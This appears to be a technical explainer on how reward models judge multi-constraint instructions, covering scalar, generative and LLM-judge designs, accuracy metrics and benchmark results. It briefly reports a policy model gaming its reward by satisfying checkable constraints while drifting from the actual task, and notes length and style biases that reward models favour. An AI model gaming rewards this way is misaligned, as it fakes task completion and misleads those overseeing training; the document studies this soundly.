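# Reward models for instruction-following: how scalar, generative and LLM-judge designs work and how accurate they are

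## What a reward model must judge when an instruction has several constraints

A reward model scores or ranks a language model's responses. Developers use its judgements in place of a person's because people cannot grade every response that a training run produces. There are three common designs. A scalar reward model is a language model with a new output layer that returns a single number for a response. A generative reward model is a language model trained on judging data to write text, usually reasoning, before its score or choice. A prompted LLM judge is a general large language model (LLM) that gets its judging task in a prompt, without having been trained for it.

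Users often attach several requirements to one request, such as a length, a format, a tone or an item to include. Each requirement that can be checked separately is a constraint. *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following* (Pyatkin, Malik and colleagues, 2025) gives everyday examples, such as answering only with yes or no, or mentioning a given word at least three times, and reports that even the strongest models of the time struggled with such constraints. Training can correct this only if the reward model detects when a response breaks a constraint, which is a different task from judging how well the response is written.

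### What the judgements are for

The simplest use of a reward model is best-of-N sampling, which leaves the language model unchanged. The language model generates N responses to one instruction, the reward model scores them, and the user gets the one with the highest score. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, notes that the "Pro" tiers of chat products often rely on related techniques, which use extra computation on a single query. Developers can also fine-tune the model on the highest-scoring responses, a method called rejection sampling.

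Preference training uses pairs of responses to the same instruction, each pair labelled to show which response is better. An algorithm such as direct preference optimization (DPO) adjusts the policy model (the language model being trained) to widen the gap in probability between the better response and the worse one. According to Lambert, a strong language model supplies the labels in most of the popular preference datasets. A wrong label pushes the policy model towards the worse response.

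During reinforcement learning, the policy model writes responses, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm changes the policy model's weights so that high-scoring responses become more likely. The cycle then repeats with new responses. One popular algorithm, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), compares several responses to the same instruction. It calculates a training signal for each response by subtracting the group's mean reward from that response's reward and dividing the result by the group's standard deviation (Ren, He and colleagues, 2026, *LsrIF*). If four responses earn 1, 1, 0.5 and 0.5, the first two get a signal of about +1 and the other two about −1. If all four earn 0.9, every signal is zero and the policy model learns nothing from them, however good or bad they were.

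### One instruction, two responses

Suppose a shop sends a language model this instruction:

> Write a notice for the Alder, a £45 oak desk lamp with a dimmable light. Use exactly three sentences, state the price, do not use the word "affordable", and keep a formal tone.

Response A is the polished one:

> The Alder is our new oak desk lamp, with a dimmable light that suits close work in the afternoon and reading in the evening. Its simple lines will suit any study. At £45, it is an affordable way to bring warmth to a room.

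Response B is plainer:

> The Alder is a desk lamp made of oak. It has a dimmable light. The price of the lamp is £45.

Response A breaks one constraint because its last sentence contains the forbidden word, while Response B meets all four. A is better written, so someone who read the two notices without the instruction would probably pick it, but checking them against the instruction would lead to B. A reward model that mostly tracks general quality will therefore reward the wrong response here with some confidence.

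*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for reward models, includes a case like this, in which the user asks for the root meaning of "politics" and wants an emoji at the end of every sentence. The rejected answers give much the same etymology as the correct one, just as fluently, but they leave some sentences without an emoji.

A response can also meet every constraint and still be bad. "The price is £45", written three times, meets all four of the shop's constraints but is useless as a notice. *LIFT* (Goldstein, Belfer and colleagues, 2026) reports a version of this in training. When the reward came only from programs that checked words and formats, the policy model often learned to earn reward by meeting the constraints while drifting away from the task. To counter this, the researchers added the task to the list as constraints on what each part of the text must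 contain. For the shop's notice, that would mean a fifth constraint, that it describe the lamp.

### Hard and soft constraints, and how they combine

Constraints can be hard, meaning a program can check them exactly, or soft, meaning they need judgement. *IFDECORATOR* (2025) gives "exactly 100 words" as an example of a hard constraint and an emotional tone as an example of a soft one. In the lamp instruction, the sentence count, the price and the forbidden word are hard constraints, and the formal tone is a soft one.

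The distinction between hard and soft constraints matters because each kind is difficult for a different checker. *VERIF* (Peng, Qi and colleagues, 2025) found that code did better on hard constraints and LLM judges did better on soft ones, with the LLMs especially weak on keywords and lengths. A program can easily do the counting that language models do poorly.

The line between constraints that code can check and those that need judgment is less clear than the definitions suggest. A program that searches for "£45" will fail a response that says "forty-five pounds". *IF-RewardBench* (Wen, Niu and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for judges of instruction-following, describes a request for ten titles of no more than eight words each. A program can easily count the words, but it must first find the titles. The paper also includes an instruction to put in bold every adjective that expresses a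 feeling. Code can check whether a word is bold, but not whether it expresses a feeling.

Constraints also combine in different ways. Wen, Ke and colleagues (2024), in *Benchmarking Complex Instruction-Following with Multiple Constraints Composition*, distinguish these:

- And: the response must meet all the constraints at once, as in the lamp instruction.
- Chain: the response must complete several tasks in order, each with its own constraints. (First describe the lamp, then give the price, finally explain how to order.)
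- Selection: a condition decides which constraints apply. (If the lamp is in stock, give the price; otherwise give the date of the next delivery.)

Any of these can be nested inside another. The same team sorted 600 instructions from a commercial chat service and found that everyday requests were fairly simple in structure, while those from businesses and researchers more often contained conditions and nesting.

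A fair score depends on how the constraints are structured. The simplest score is the share of constraints that a response meets, which gives Response A 3/4. For a conditional instruction, Ren and colleagues count only the branch that applies, because otherwise a correct response would lose marks for leaving out the delivery date of a lamp that is in stock. For a sequence, they multiply the reward for each step by a factor λ, between 0 and 1, for every earlier step that failed. If only the first of three steps fails and λ is 0.5, the score is (0 + 0.5 + 0.5)/3 = 0.33, compared with a plain average of (0 + 1 + 1)/3 = 0.67. Other developers give no partial credit. The training recipe in *Rufus-Air* (2026), with two to six constraints per instruction, gives a positive reward only to a response that meets every one, so Response A would get no credit for the three it meets.

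### Verifying constraints and ranking responses

A judge can face two tasks, verification and ranking. In verification, it checks one response against one constraint and answers yes or no. In ranking, it orders several responses to the same instruction by how well they follow it. It can rank them by answering a checklist with one yes/no question per constraint and comparing the share of constraints each response meets, or by judging each response or pair as a whole, without a checklist.

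Accuracy at checking constraints does not guarantee accuracy at ranking responses, or the reverse. Suppose a judge checks both lamp notices and gets seven of the eight verdicts right, but overlooks the word "affordable". Both responses now score 4/4, so the judge cannot rank one above the other. Suppose instead that its only mistakes are to find both notices informal. It has made two mistakes, but the scores are 2/4 and 3/4, and B still ranks higher. Errors that lower every response's score equally leave the ranking unchanged, while one missed violation can remove the only difference between two responses. Best-of-N, preference training and GRPO all depend on comparisons, so the missed violation does them more harm.

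Testing a ranking requires pairs in which one response is indisputably better, and the share of constraints met is not enough to identify them. Suppose Response C's only fault is that it has four sentences, while Response D has three sentences but is chatty and omits the price. C meets three constraints and D meets two, but someone with room for exactly three sentences would still choose D. Ranking C higher assumes that the constraints matter equally, and the instruction gives no basis for that assumption.

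Wen and colleagues avoid this in *IF-RewardBench* by using a dominance rule, which prefers one response to another only if it does at least as well on every constraint and strictly better on at least one. In symbols, let $j_{uk}$ be 1 if response $u$ meets constraint $k$ and 0 otherwise. Then $v$ beats $u$ when $j_{vk} \ge j_{uk}$ for every $k$, and $j_{vk} > j_{uk}$ for some $k$. B beats A under this rule, whatever weight the shop gives each constraint. Neither C nor D beats the other, so a test should leave the pair out.

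Even this rule lets some doubtful pairs through, because a yes/no verdict doesn't show how badly a response broke a constraint. A response of four sentences and one of forty can both fail the same length limit. Annotators for *IF-RewardBench* therefore removed pairs in which both responses broke a constraint but the supposed loser broke it less badly. They also removed pairs in which the responses differed greatly in writing quality, or in which the loser was better written. All the responses to each instruction came from a single model, also to keep their style similar. Malik and colleagues similarly checked by hand that obeying the constraint had not spoiled the correct response.

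These precautions are sensible, but they limit what the benchmarks measure. Annotators applying the *IF-RewardBench* rules would probably discard the lamp pair, since A is clearly better written. Such benchmarks measure how well a judge detects a failure to follow instructions when the responses are roughly equal in quality. A judge could well be less accurate when the response that breaks an instruction is the better one in other respects.

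### Measures of verification

A hypothetical judge checks 100 constraints, of which 75 were followed and 25 were violated. This split is realistic, since 74.6% of the constraints in *IF-RewardBench* are labelled "followed". The judge correctly passes 70 of the 75 followed constraints and catches 10 of the 25 violations.

The judge is correct on 70 of the 75 "followed" cases and 10 of the 25 "not followed" cases, so its plain accuracy is 80%. A judge that always answered "followed" would get 75%. Balanced accuracy corrects for this imbalance by averaging the success rates on the two classes, which gives the first judge 67%. The judge that always answers "followed" gets 50%, because it scores 100% on one class and 0% on the other.

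F1 on violations looks only at how well a judge finds breaches. It combines precision (of the constraints that the judge flagged, how many were really violated) with recall (of the real violations, how many the judge flagged). The judge flagged 15 constraints, 10 of them rightly, so its precision is 0.67. Its recall is 10/25, or 0.40. F1 is the harmonic mean of the two:

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times 0.67 \times 0.40}{0.67 + 0.40} = 0.50$$

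One can compute the same measure for the "followed" class, and the result is a flattering 0.88. It means little, since the judge that always says "followed" gets 0.86. F1 on violations has a trap of its own: a judge that flagged all 100 constraints would score 0.40, so 0.50 is a modest result. (These floors come from pooling all 100 verdicts. They shift when a benchmark computes F1 for each example and then averages, as *IF-RewardBench* does.)

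Wen and colleagues use the Matthews correlation coefficient to compare types of constraint that responses break at different rates. The coefficient is 1 for perfect verdicts and 0 for verdicts unrelated to the truth. The judge above gets 0.40.

### Measures of ranking

Pairwise accuracy is the share of preference pairs in which the judge picks the better response, so guessing gives 50%. Best-of-four accuracy, which Malik and colleagues use, is the share of items in which the judge ranks the one correct response above three incorrect ones, which guessing achieves 25% of the time.

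The same scores can give very different results under the two measures. Suppose a reward model gives the correct response 2.1 and the three incorrect ones 2.6, 1.4 and 0.3. It orders two of the three pairs correctly, for a pairwise accuracy of 67%, but fails the item in best-of-four because an incorrect response scored highest. Percentages from the two kinds of test are also not directly comparable, because guessing gets 50% on pairs and 25% on best-of-four. A pairwise accuracy of 70% and a best-of-four accuracy of 55% are each 40% of the way from guessing to a perfect score.

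Kendall correlation, written τ, measures agreement between two whole rankings. It runs from −1 (reversed) through 0 (unrelated) to 1 (identical). Without ties, it is the number of pairs in the right order minus the number in the wrong order, divided by the number of pairs. Five responses make ten pairs. If a judge orders eight of them correctly and two wrongly, τ is (8 − 2)/10 = 0.6. Turning the formula round gives the share of pairs in the right order:

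$$\text{share correct} = \frac{1 + \tau}{2}$$

A correlation of 0.6 means the judge orders 80% of pairs correctly. A correlation of 0.13 means it orders 56.5% correctly, which is close to the 50% expected from guessing.

Ties make the conversion inaccurate, and they are common when scores come from a short list of constraints, because four constraints allow only five different scores. *IF-RewardBench* uses a variant, τ-b, that adjusts for ties. Suppose the judge again orders eight of the ten pairs correctly, but gives equal scores to the two responses in each of the other pairs. Then τ-b is 8/√(10 × 8), or 0.89. The formula would convert this to 95%, although the judge ordered only 80% of the pairs correctly. Percentages converted from τ-b scores are therefore only approximate.

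## Scalar reward models

Developers train a scalar reward model on preference pairs, and it scores each response with a single number and no explanation. It takes little compute to run and makes fine distinctions between responses, but it has no obvious way to count sentences or search for a forbidden word.

### From text to one number

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. Each layer computes a new list of numbers, called a hidden state, for every token. When the model writes text, its output layer converts the hidden state of the latest token into a probability for each possible next token.

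To build a reward model, developers swap that output layer for a much smaller one. The input is now the instruction followed by a finished response. The new layer takes the last token's final hidden state, $h$, and returns a weighted sum:

$$r = w \cdot h + b$$

Here $w$ holds one learned weight for each number in $h$, and $b$ is a constant. The last token's hidden state can include information from all the text before it, so it can in principle reflect the whole response. But $h$ is the new layer's only input. If $h$ contains no information about the word "affordable" in the polished lamp notice, the reward cannot depend on that word.

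### The Bradley-Terry model

Nobody knows what reward a lamp notice deserves in absolute terms, but a person can say which of two notices is better. The Bradley-Terry model, which the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952, connects such choices to scores. If $y_w$ is the preferred response to instruction $x$ and $y_l$ is the other one, the probability of that preference is

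$$P(y_w \succ y_l \mid x) = \sigma(r_w - r_l) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_w - r_l)}}$$

The function σ, called the sigmoid, squeezes any gap between the two rewards into a probability between 0 and 1. Training adjusts the model's weights to make the labels in the data as probable as possible, which means lowering the average of this loss:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma(r_w - r_l)$$

Suppose Response B, the plain lamp notice, is labeled better than Response A, and the model gives B a reward of 1.2 and A a reward of 0.4. The gap is 0.8, so the probability is 0.69 and the loss is −ln 0.69, or 0.37. If the rewards were swapped, the probability would be 0.31 and the loss 1.17.

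The formula uses only the difference between the two rewards, so rewards of 101.2 and 100.4 would give the same probability and loss as 1.2 and 0.4. The model could even add a different constant for every instruction without changing the loss. A reward of 1.2 therefore doesn't mean that a response met its constraints, and there is no natural threshold above which a response passes. Rewards for different instructions, such as 1.2 for a lamp notice and 0.9 for a poem, can't be compared either. Best-of-N and GRPO avoid the problem because they compare responses to the same instruction.

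The gap also determines how strongly each pair pulls on the model. The slope of the loss with respect to the gap has size $1 - P$:

| Reward gap (preferred minus other) | Probability of the label | Loss | Strength of the pull |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.98 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| 0.8 | 0.69 | 0.37 | 0.31 |
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.69 | 0.50 |
| −0.8 | 0.31 | 1.17 | 0.69 |
| −4 | 0.02 | 4.02 | 0.98 |

Badly misranked pairs affect training most, and pairs that the model already ranks correctly by a wide margin have almost no effect. This is sensible when the labels are right, but a wrong label strongly pushes a model that ranks the pair correctly toward the wrong ranking.

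However, the size of the change to the weights depends on something else as well. Xie, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *When Distance Distracts*, worked out the full gradient and found a second factor, the distance between the two responses' hidden states. For the final layer the relation is exact:

$$\|\nabla_w \mathcal{L}\| = (1 - P)\,\|h_w - h_l\|$$

When a model misranks two pairs equally, it learns more from the pair whose responses have hidden states further apart. With a gap of −0.8, the update to the final layer has size 6.9 if the hidden states are 10 units apart, but only 0.69 if they are 1 unit apart. Two notices that differ by a single forbidden word may well have very similar hidden states, and so produce a small update.

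### Adding detail to the score

A preference label records which of two responses was preferred but not by how much. One remedy is to give pairs with a clearer preference more weight in the loss. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) reports that INF-ORM, a reward model from 2024, used this approach. GPT-4o graded each preferred response as slightly better, better or much better than the other, and the pair's loss was multiplied by 1, 3 or 10 respectively.

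ArmoRM, an 8-billion-parameter model, learns from ratings instead of pairwise preferences. Wang, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretable Preferences via Multi-Objective Reward Modeling and Mixture-of-Experts*, note that many preference datasets began as ratings on several qualities. Once the ratings are converted to pairs, a 5 against a 1 gets the same label as a 3 against a 2. They therefore trained a layer that predicts 19 separate ratings, including helpfulness, honesty, code style and verbosity. Two of the 19 measure instruction-following, one for general requests and one for code.

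A second, small network, called a gating network, takes only the instruction as input and returns 19 weights that add up to one. The reward is the weighted sum of the ratings, so safety can count for a lot when a request is dangerous and for little when it is a maths problem. To see what this could do for the lamp notices, take just three ratings on a scale from 0 to 1, with invented values:

| | Instruction-following | Helpfulness | Honesty | Reward with weights 0.6, 0.3, 0.1 | Reward with weights 0.2, 0.7, 0.1 |
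|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Response A | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.66 | 0.82 |
| Response B | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.81 | 0.69 |

ArmoRM's gating network weights the model's separate scores differently depending on the instruction. As a result, no single direction in its hidden states corresponds to a higher reward for every instruction. *reward-lens* (2026), a software library for examining the insides of reward models, has to account for this.

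Wang and colleagues also found that most of the 19 ratings rose with verbosity. They subtracted a multiple of the verbosity rating from each of the others, choosing the multiple so that the correlation with verbosity fell to zero on a reference dataset. The whole procedure took little compute because they started from an existing reward model, kept its weights fixed, and trained only the rating layer on a CPU and the gating network on one GPU.

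ArmoRM gives one general instruction-following rating for the entire instruction, not a separate score for each constraint. The ratings it learned from include GPT-4's, so it inherits that model's oversights. Its rating layer only takes weighted sums of a fixed hidden state, so it can use information about a violation only if the hidden state already contains it.

*Quantile Regression for Distributional Reward Models in RLHF* (Dorka, 2024) kept this arrangement but replaced each predicted rating with a distribution. The model, QRM, predicts several quantiles of each rating, such as the value that 90% of ratings fall below. The training loss for that quantile penalizes an estimate that is too low nine times as heavily as one that is too high by the same amount, which pushes the estimate up to the right level. A gating network again mixes the qualities, and the reward is the average of the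 resulting distribution.

The distribution of ratings matters when raters disagree. Suppose half of them rate one response 0.2 and half rate it 0.9, while all of them rate another response 0.55. Both average 0.55, so best-of-N with the average reward cannot distinguish them. Dorka proposes scoring responses by the average of $-e^{-\lambda r}$, which penalizes low ratings heavily. With λ set to 5, the divisive response scores −0.19 and the other −0.06. A policy model trained with a score of this kind produced fewer extremely bad responses.

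This could help with soft constraints, since people disagree about whether a tone is formal. It helps less with hard constraints, such as writing a notice in three sentences, because the spread is meant to capture disagreement among raters, and raters who check carefully will agree on the count. The spread isn't meant to capture the model's uncertainty about whether it counted correctly.

### Better data instead of a better loss

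*Skywork-Reward-V2* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) presents eight models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters that use the plain Bradley-Terry loss and output a single score. The new part is the dataset of 40 million preference pairs, gathered mostly from public sources. The main models were trained on a curated 26 million of these pairs.

Curation began with about a million pairs and eight rounds of joint work by people and language models. For each pair, a language model described the task and wrote a guideline for judging it. Human annotators then checked the labels, using search engines for facts and running code where necessary. An annotator whose guideline mentions the forbidden word, for example, is much more likely to label the lamp pair correctly than one who only reads the two notices. These human labels served as the test set for a reward model trained on labels from language models.

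Each round then concentrated on that reward model's mistakes. For each human-labelled pair that it misranked, the researchers retrieved up to eight similar unchecked pairs. For each pair that it ranked correctly with probability $p$, they retrieved up to $8(1-p)$, rounded up, so a probability of 0.69 allowed up to three. A group of language models voted on the labels for the retrieved pairs, with similar human-labelled pairs in the prompt as examples.

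The second stage applied the results to tens of millions of pairs with no further human work. A pair kept its existing label if the best reward model so far agreed with that label; otherwise, language models judged the pair again. Another filter kept a pair when both a reward model trained only on human-checked pairs and at least one other judge agreed with the original label.

Liu and colleagues found that adding 12 million uncurated pairs did not improve their starting model. In a smaller experiment on the first round, filtering by language models alone added 0.1 points to the average benchmark score, which could be noise, while human curation added 2.3. Annotators who had only the conversation and the two responses raised the average from 71.0 to 71.4. With the written guidelines they raised it to 72.1, and with the full protocol, including search and other tools, to 74.2.

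Liu and colleagues argue that data has held back open reward models more than the choice of loss. They compared reward models built on Google's Gemma 2 27B, and all the versions with altered losses or architectures, including QRM, had a lower average score than the original Skywork model. They limit that claim to this model family. Xie and colleagues got a similar result at a smaller scale, where weighting pairs by the size of the win gave no consistent gain. ArmoRM beat a plain Bradley-Terry model with the same backbone in its own paper, but it had both extra training data and a new design, so the comparison cannot separate their effects.

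### What controlled training runs found

Published reward models differ in so many ways that it is hard to tell from comparing them why some are more accurate. For *RewardBench 2*, Malik and colleagues therefore trained 120 Bradley-Terry models, varying the starting model, the data and the length of training. They drew the data from about 270,000 pairs judged by GPT-4o, made for the Allen Institute for AI's Tulu 3 models, and 80,000 pairs that the Skywork team had selected from existing datasets.

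This table gives their 2025 results for models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. Each cell shows accuracy on precise instruction-following, where guessing gets 25%, followed by the average across the benchmark's six domains.

| Starting model | Tulu pairs | Skywork pairs | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu 3 8B, supervised fine-tuning only | 35.6 / 63.5 | 37.5 / 66.7 | 38.8 / 68.2 |
| Tulu 3 8B, after preference training | 33.1 / 62.0 | 39.4 / 66.0 | 38.8 / 68.7 |
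| Tulu 3 8B, after reinforcement learning | 35.0 / 62.5 | 38.8 / 65.2 | 40.0 / 68.7 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct | 31.9 / 63.7 | 31.9 / 64.5 | 44.4 / 73.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 45.0 / 69.4 | 38.1 / 70.5 | 44.4 / 72.8 |

Combining the collections gave the best average for every starting model, but the best constraint score in only three of the five rows. The constraint test has just 160 items, so each score has a sampling error of about four points. Most of the differences within a row could therefore be due to chance, though Qwen's increase from 31.9% to 44.4% probably isn't.

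The starting model made a clearer difference. With both collections, reward models built on the raw pretrained versions of Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B each scored 36.2% on constraints, against 44.4% for those built on the versions trained to follow instructions. Malik and colleagues conclude that abilities gained in that later training carry over to the reward model. A model that has learned to obey constraints plausibly also represents them better in its hidden states, but the experiment did not test this.

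Larger models scored higher on average but not on constraints. Going from Llama 3.1 8B Instruct to the 70B version raised the average from 72.8% to 76.1%, while accuracy on constraints went from 44.4% to 41.9%. The fully supervised Tulu model showed the same pattern, with constraint accuracy of 38.8% at 8B and 36.9% at 70B. Both drops are within the noise, but if this design were limited by model size, a model nearly nine times as large should have done visibly better.

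Developers usually train reward models for only one epoch (one pass through the data) to avoid overfitting. Malik and colleagues found that a second epoch raised the average score in four of five settings but raised accuracy on constraints in only two. After a third epoch, accuracy on constraints was lower than after one epoch in all five. The column headings in the paper's epoch results are out of order, so these figures come from matching the columns to its main results. The changes are small, but they suggest that further epochs teach the model more about patterns common across its preference data than about obeying constraints.

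### Why constraints are hard for this design

The usual explanation starts with the single forward pass, one run of the text through the model's layers. A person checking the lamp notice would count the sentences, look for the price, and then scan for the forbidden word. A scalar model has to make all three checks within a fixed number of layers, without writing down a count or rereading a doubtful sentence, and then fit the results into one hidden state.

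This argument rests on the architecture, and the nearest experimental support is indirect. In *Fast-Slow Thinking RM*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained one 8-billion-parameter model to judge responses either in a single pass or after reasoning in writing. It averaged 77.6% across three benchmarks in a single pass and 84.2% with written reasoning. But the single-pass mode compared two responses in one prompt instead of scoring each alone, and the benchmarks covered chat, safety, reasoning and similar tasks, not constraints. The result shows that the model judged less accurately in a single pass, but not that a single pass prevented it from counting.

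The Skywork models are evidence that the single pass is only part of the problem. The first-generation model on Llama 3.1 8B scored 42.5% on the constraint test in *RewardBench 2*. The V2 model on the same base scored 66% in 2025, still producing a single number in one pass. Better data must have supplied most of that gain, but it did not work equally well on every base model, since the V2 model on Qwen3 8B reached only about 50%. It is still unknown how accurate a single pass can be.

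A second difficulty is that preference labels record which response won but not why, so the model learns whatever features winners tend to share. Length is the best-documented example. In 2023, *Loose lips sink ships* plotted reward against length for 4,000 outputs and found a strong correlation. *Following Length Constraints in Instructions* (2024) traces this to the people and language models that label the pairs, both of which tend to favour longer responses. A reward model with this bias will be least reliable on instructions that ask for brevity.

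Besides length bias, *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) measures reward models' biases towards more paragraphs, words repeated from the question, exclamation marks and bold text. *Beyond Reward Hacking* (2025) reduced length bias by changing the training objective, but *One Bias After Another* (2026) reports that such biases persist in reward models.

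Scalar reward models can favour style over correctness. RM-Bench is a benchmark of correct and incorrect answers written in different styles, and in its hard cases the incorrect answer has the more elaborate presentation. Liu and colleagues found that the earlier Skywork model on Gemma 2 27B scored 42.1% on these cases, worse than guessing, but 88.9% when style favoured the correct answer. The V2 model on Llama 3.1 8B scored 86.5% on the hard cases, so better data can remove much of the bias. The polished lamp notice with the forbidden word is a similar case, but RM-Bench tests correctness, so applying its results to constraints is an inference.

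Style bias probably explains less of the failure on *RewardBench 2*, where all four responses to an instruction come from one model, so their style and quality are similar. A reward model that scores 40% on such items seems to miss the violation, rather than detect it but still score the response higher for its better prose.

The Bradley-Terry setup may also contribute to the problem. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists among the setup's limits that it does not allow ties and compresses every quality into one number. If two notices both meet all four constraints, the annotator must still pick a winner and will do so based on something else, such as style. Training on many such pairs would teach the model to reward style. How often this happens in real preference data is unclear.

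Researchers have directly tested only one part of this explanation on constraints, the weak updates from near-identical pairs. Xie and colleagues divided each pair's loss by the distance between its hidden states, measured relative to a running average, so that close pairs counted for more. With a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model and 80,000 training pairs, accuracy on the 160 *RewardBench 2* constraint items rose from 23.75% to 31.87%, a gain of 13 items that took the model from slightly below guessing to a little above it. On pairs made from IFEval, another test of instruction-following, accuracy barely changed, from 54.8% to 54.7%. It is well established that near-identical pairs weaken the gradient, but this seems to explain only a modest part of the trouble with constraints.

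### Speed, cost and graded scores

Scalar models are still attractive because a training run needs so many judgements. Roitman (2026), in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models*, roughly estimates that specialised models that decide in one or a few passes take 10 to 70 milliseconds per decision, while a language model that writes out its answer takes half a second to five seconds and costs 40 to 400 times as much. These figures depend heavily on hardware and text length. Scoring 1,000 responses one after another would take 50 seconds at 50 milliseconds each, and 33 minutes at two seconds each.

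Scoring responses one at a time also takes less work than comparing every pair, and the saving grows with the number of responses. Sixteen responses need 16 scores but 120 pairwise comparisons. Scalar scores are often good enough. Wu and colleagues found that scalar models did better than models that reason in writing on the easier cases in RM-Bench.

Scalar models also have the advantage of finely graded scores. When Malik and colleagues asked general language models to rate responses from 1 to 10, the models often gave several of the four candidates the same rating. A scalar model returns a decimal number, so exact ties are rare. This helps GRPO, which gets a training signal from a group of responses only if their rewards differ.

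But a difference in reward may not reflect a difference in quality. Suppose four responses all meet every constraint and score 2.31, 2.30, 2.30 and 2.29. GRPO divides each score's distance from the group's mean by the group's standard deviation, which is only 0.007, so the first response gets a signal of +1.4 and the last −1.4. These signals are as strong as they would be if one response had followed the instruction and another had ignored it. *RewardBench 2* has a domain that tests for this problem, using questions with many right answers, such as naming a colour of the rainbow. To do well there, a reward model must leave a wider gap between right and wrong answers than between one right answer and another.

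## Generative reward models that reason before they score

A generative reward model keeps the output layer that a scalar model discards, so it can write notes before it judges. For the lamp notices, it could number the sentences, look for the price, quote the word "affordable", and then base its verdict on those notes. The architecture allows this, but whether the model does it depends on training. Researchers have tried several ways of extracting a score from the text and of rewarding the model for what it writes.

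### A critique followed by a number

Critique-out-Loud (CLoud) stays closest to the scalar design. *Critique-out-Loud Reward Models* (Ankner, Paul and colleagues, 2024) describes a model with two output layers, one for text and one for a scalar score. The model reads an instruction and one response, writes a critique of the response, and then returns a single number. The scalar layer works as before, but the last hidden state it uses now comes after the critique and can include information from it.

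Training needs critiques as well as preference labels, and a much larger model, Llama 3.1 405B Instruct, supplied both. There are three steps:

1. Fine-tune the model to imitate the larger model's critiques.
2. Have the fine-tuned model write its own critique of every response, and put these in place of the larger model's.
3. Train the scalar layer on the new critiques, while continuing to train the model to write them.

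The loss in the last step adds a critique $c$ to the Bradley-Terry loss and a second term for the writing:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\big(r(x, y_w, c_w) - r(x, y_l, c_l)\big) + \lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{critique}}$$

The second term is large when the model gives the critique text a low probability, and λ sets the term's weight. Replacing the critiques matters because, in use, the scalar layer receives only critiques the model wrote itself. When Ankner and colleagues trained the layer on the larger model's critiques instead, accuracy fell clearly at both model sizes they tried.

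On RewardBench, a general benchmark of preference pairs, CLoud beat a scalar model by 4.65 points on Llama 3 8B and by 5.84 points on the 70B version. But CLoud had learned from the 405B model's critiques, while the scalar models saw only its labels, so some of the gain may come from the extra training data. In *Inference-Time Scaling for Generalist Reward Modeling*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) at the AI company DeepSeek rebuilt several designs on Gemma 2 27B and found almost no gain from CLoud, which averaged 68.7% over four sets of test pairs, compared with 68.6% for the plain Bradley-Terry model.

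The same team sampled several critiques of each response and combined the rewards. The critiques varied a lot, but the rewards hardly changed, and eight samples raised the average by only 0.3 points. The scalar layer may have relied more on the response than on the critique.

### A verdict read from one token

Mahan, Phung and colleagues (2024), in *Generative Reward Models*, did without the scalar layer. Their model reads the instruction and both responses, and the prompt asks for the letter of the better one. The probabilities that the ordinary output layer gives to "A" and "B" then serve as the preference. In the simplest version the model answers at once, and training raises the probability of the correct letter, $I$:

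$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \pi(I \mid x, y_1, y_2)$$

If the model gives "B" a probability of 0.6 for the lamp notices, the loss is 0.51.

In the version that reasons, the model writes an analysis before the letter. One analysis might be unlucky, so Mahan and colleagues sampled 32 and took a majority vote. The votes also give a probability: if 24 of the 32 analyses end in "B", the preference for B is 0.75. That is still a comparison and not a score. To get a score for a single response, one can compare it with a fixed reference response and take the log odds:

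$$r(x, y) - r(x, y_{\text{ref}}) = \log \frac{p}{1-p}$$

A response that beats the reference with probability 0.75 gets a reward of 1.10.

The training analyses came from the model itself. It wrote analyses of labelled pairs, and the researchers sorted these by whether the final letter matched the label. One method fine-tuned the model on the successful analyses only. The other used DPO to make the successful ones more likely relative to the failures. Writing $r_w$ for an analysis that reached the right letter $I_w$, and $r_l$ for one that reached the wrong letter $I_l$, its loss is

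$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi(I_w, r_w \mid x, y_1, y_2)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(I_w, r_w \mid x, y_1, y_2)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi(I_l, r_l \mid x, y_1, y_2)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(I_l, r_l \mid x, y_1, y_2)}\right)$$

Here $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is a fixed earlier copy of the model, and β controls how far training may move away from it.

In a 2024 test on held-out pairs from the training dataset, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct scored 67.75% as a prompted judge, 67.4% after fine-tuning on successes alone, and 73.9% after DPO, which also learned from failures. A Bradley-Terry model built on the same base model was about as accurate as the DPO version. The abstract reports a clear advantage for the generative models only on data unlike the training set.

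In one of the paper's examples, the user sets a numerical constraint by asking for two animal species that live in the ocean. One response names two, and the other lists sharks, whales and dolphins. The DPO-trained judge chose the shorter response and cited the request for two in its written reasoning, while the untrained judge described the longer list as more comprehensive. The researchers picked this single case, but a judge would ideally check the count in writing, as the DPO-trained one did here.

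### Self-written principles and repeated votes

Liu and colleagues proposed DeepSeek-GRM as an alternative to CLoud and the others. It reads an instruction with any number of responses, writes principles for judging that case, critiques the responses against them, and then gives each response a score from 1 to 10. A program extracts the scores from the text. For the lamp notices, a useful principle would be that the notice must avoid the forbidden word.

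The researchers first trained the model on judgements it had written. They discarded judgements that ranked the wrong response first, and cases the model got right every time, because these were too easy for it to learn from. For cases it rarely got right, they sometimes put the correct answer in the prompt. This produced more usable examples but also led to shortcuts in some critiques, especially on reasoning tasks.

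The next stage was reinforcement learning with GRPO. The reward was +1 if the model scored the labelled best response strictly higher than every other response, and −1 otherwise, so a tie at the top counted as a mistake. Even without the earlier stage of selected judgements, reinforcement learning raised the average on the four test sets from 66.1% to 68.7%.

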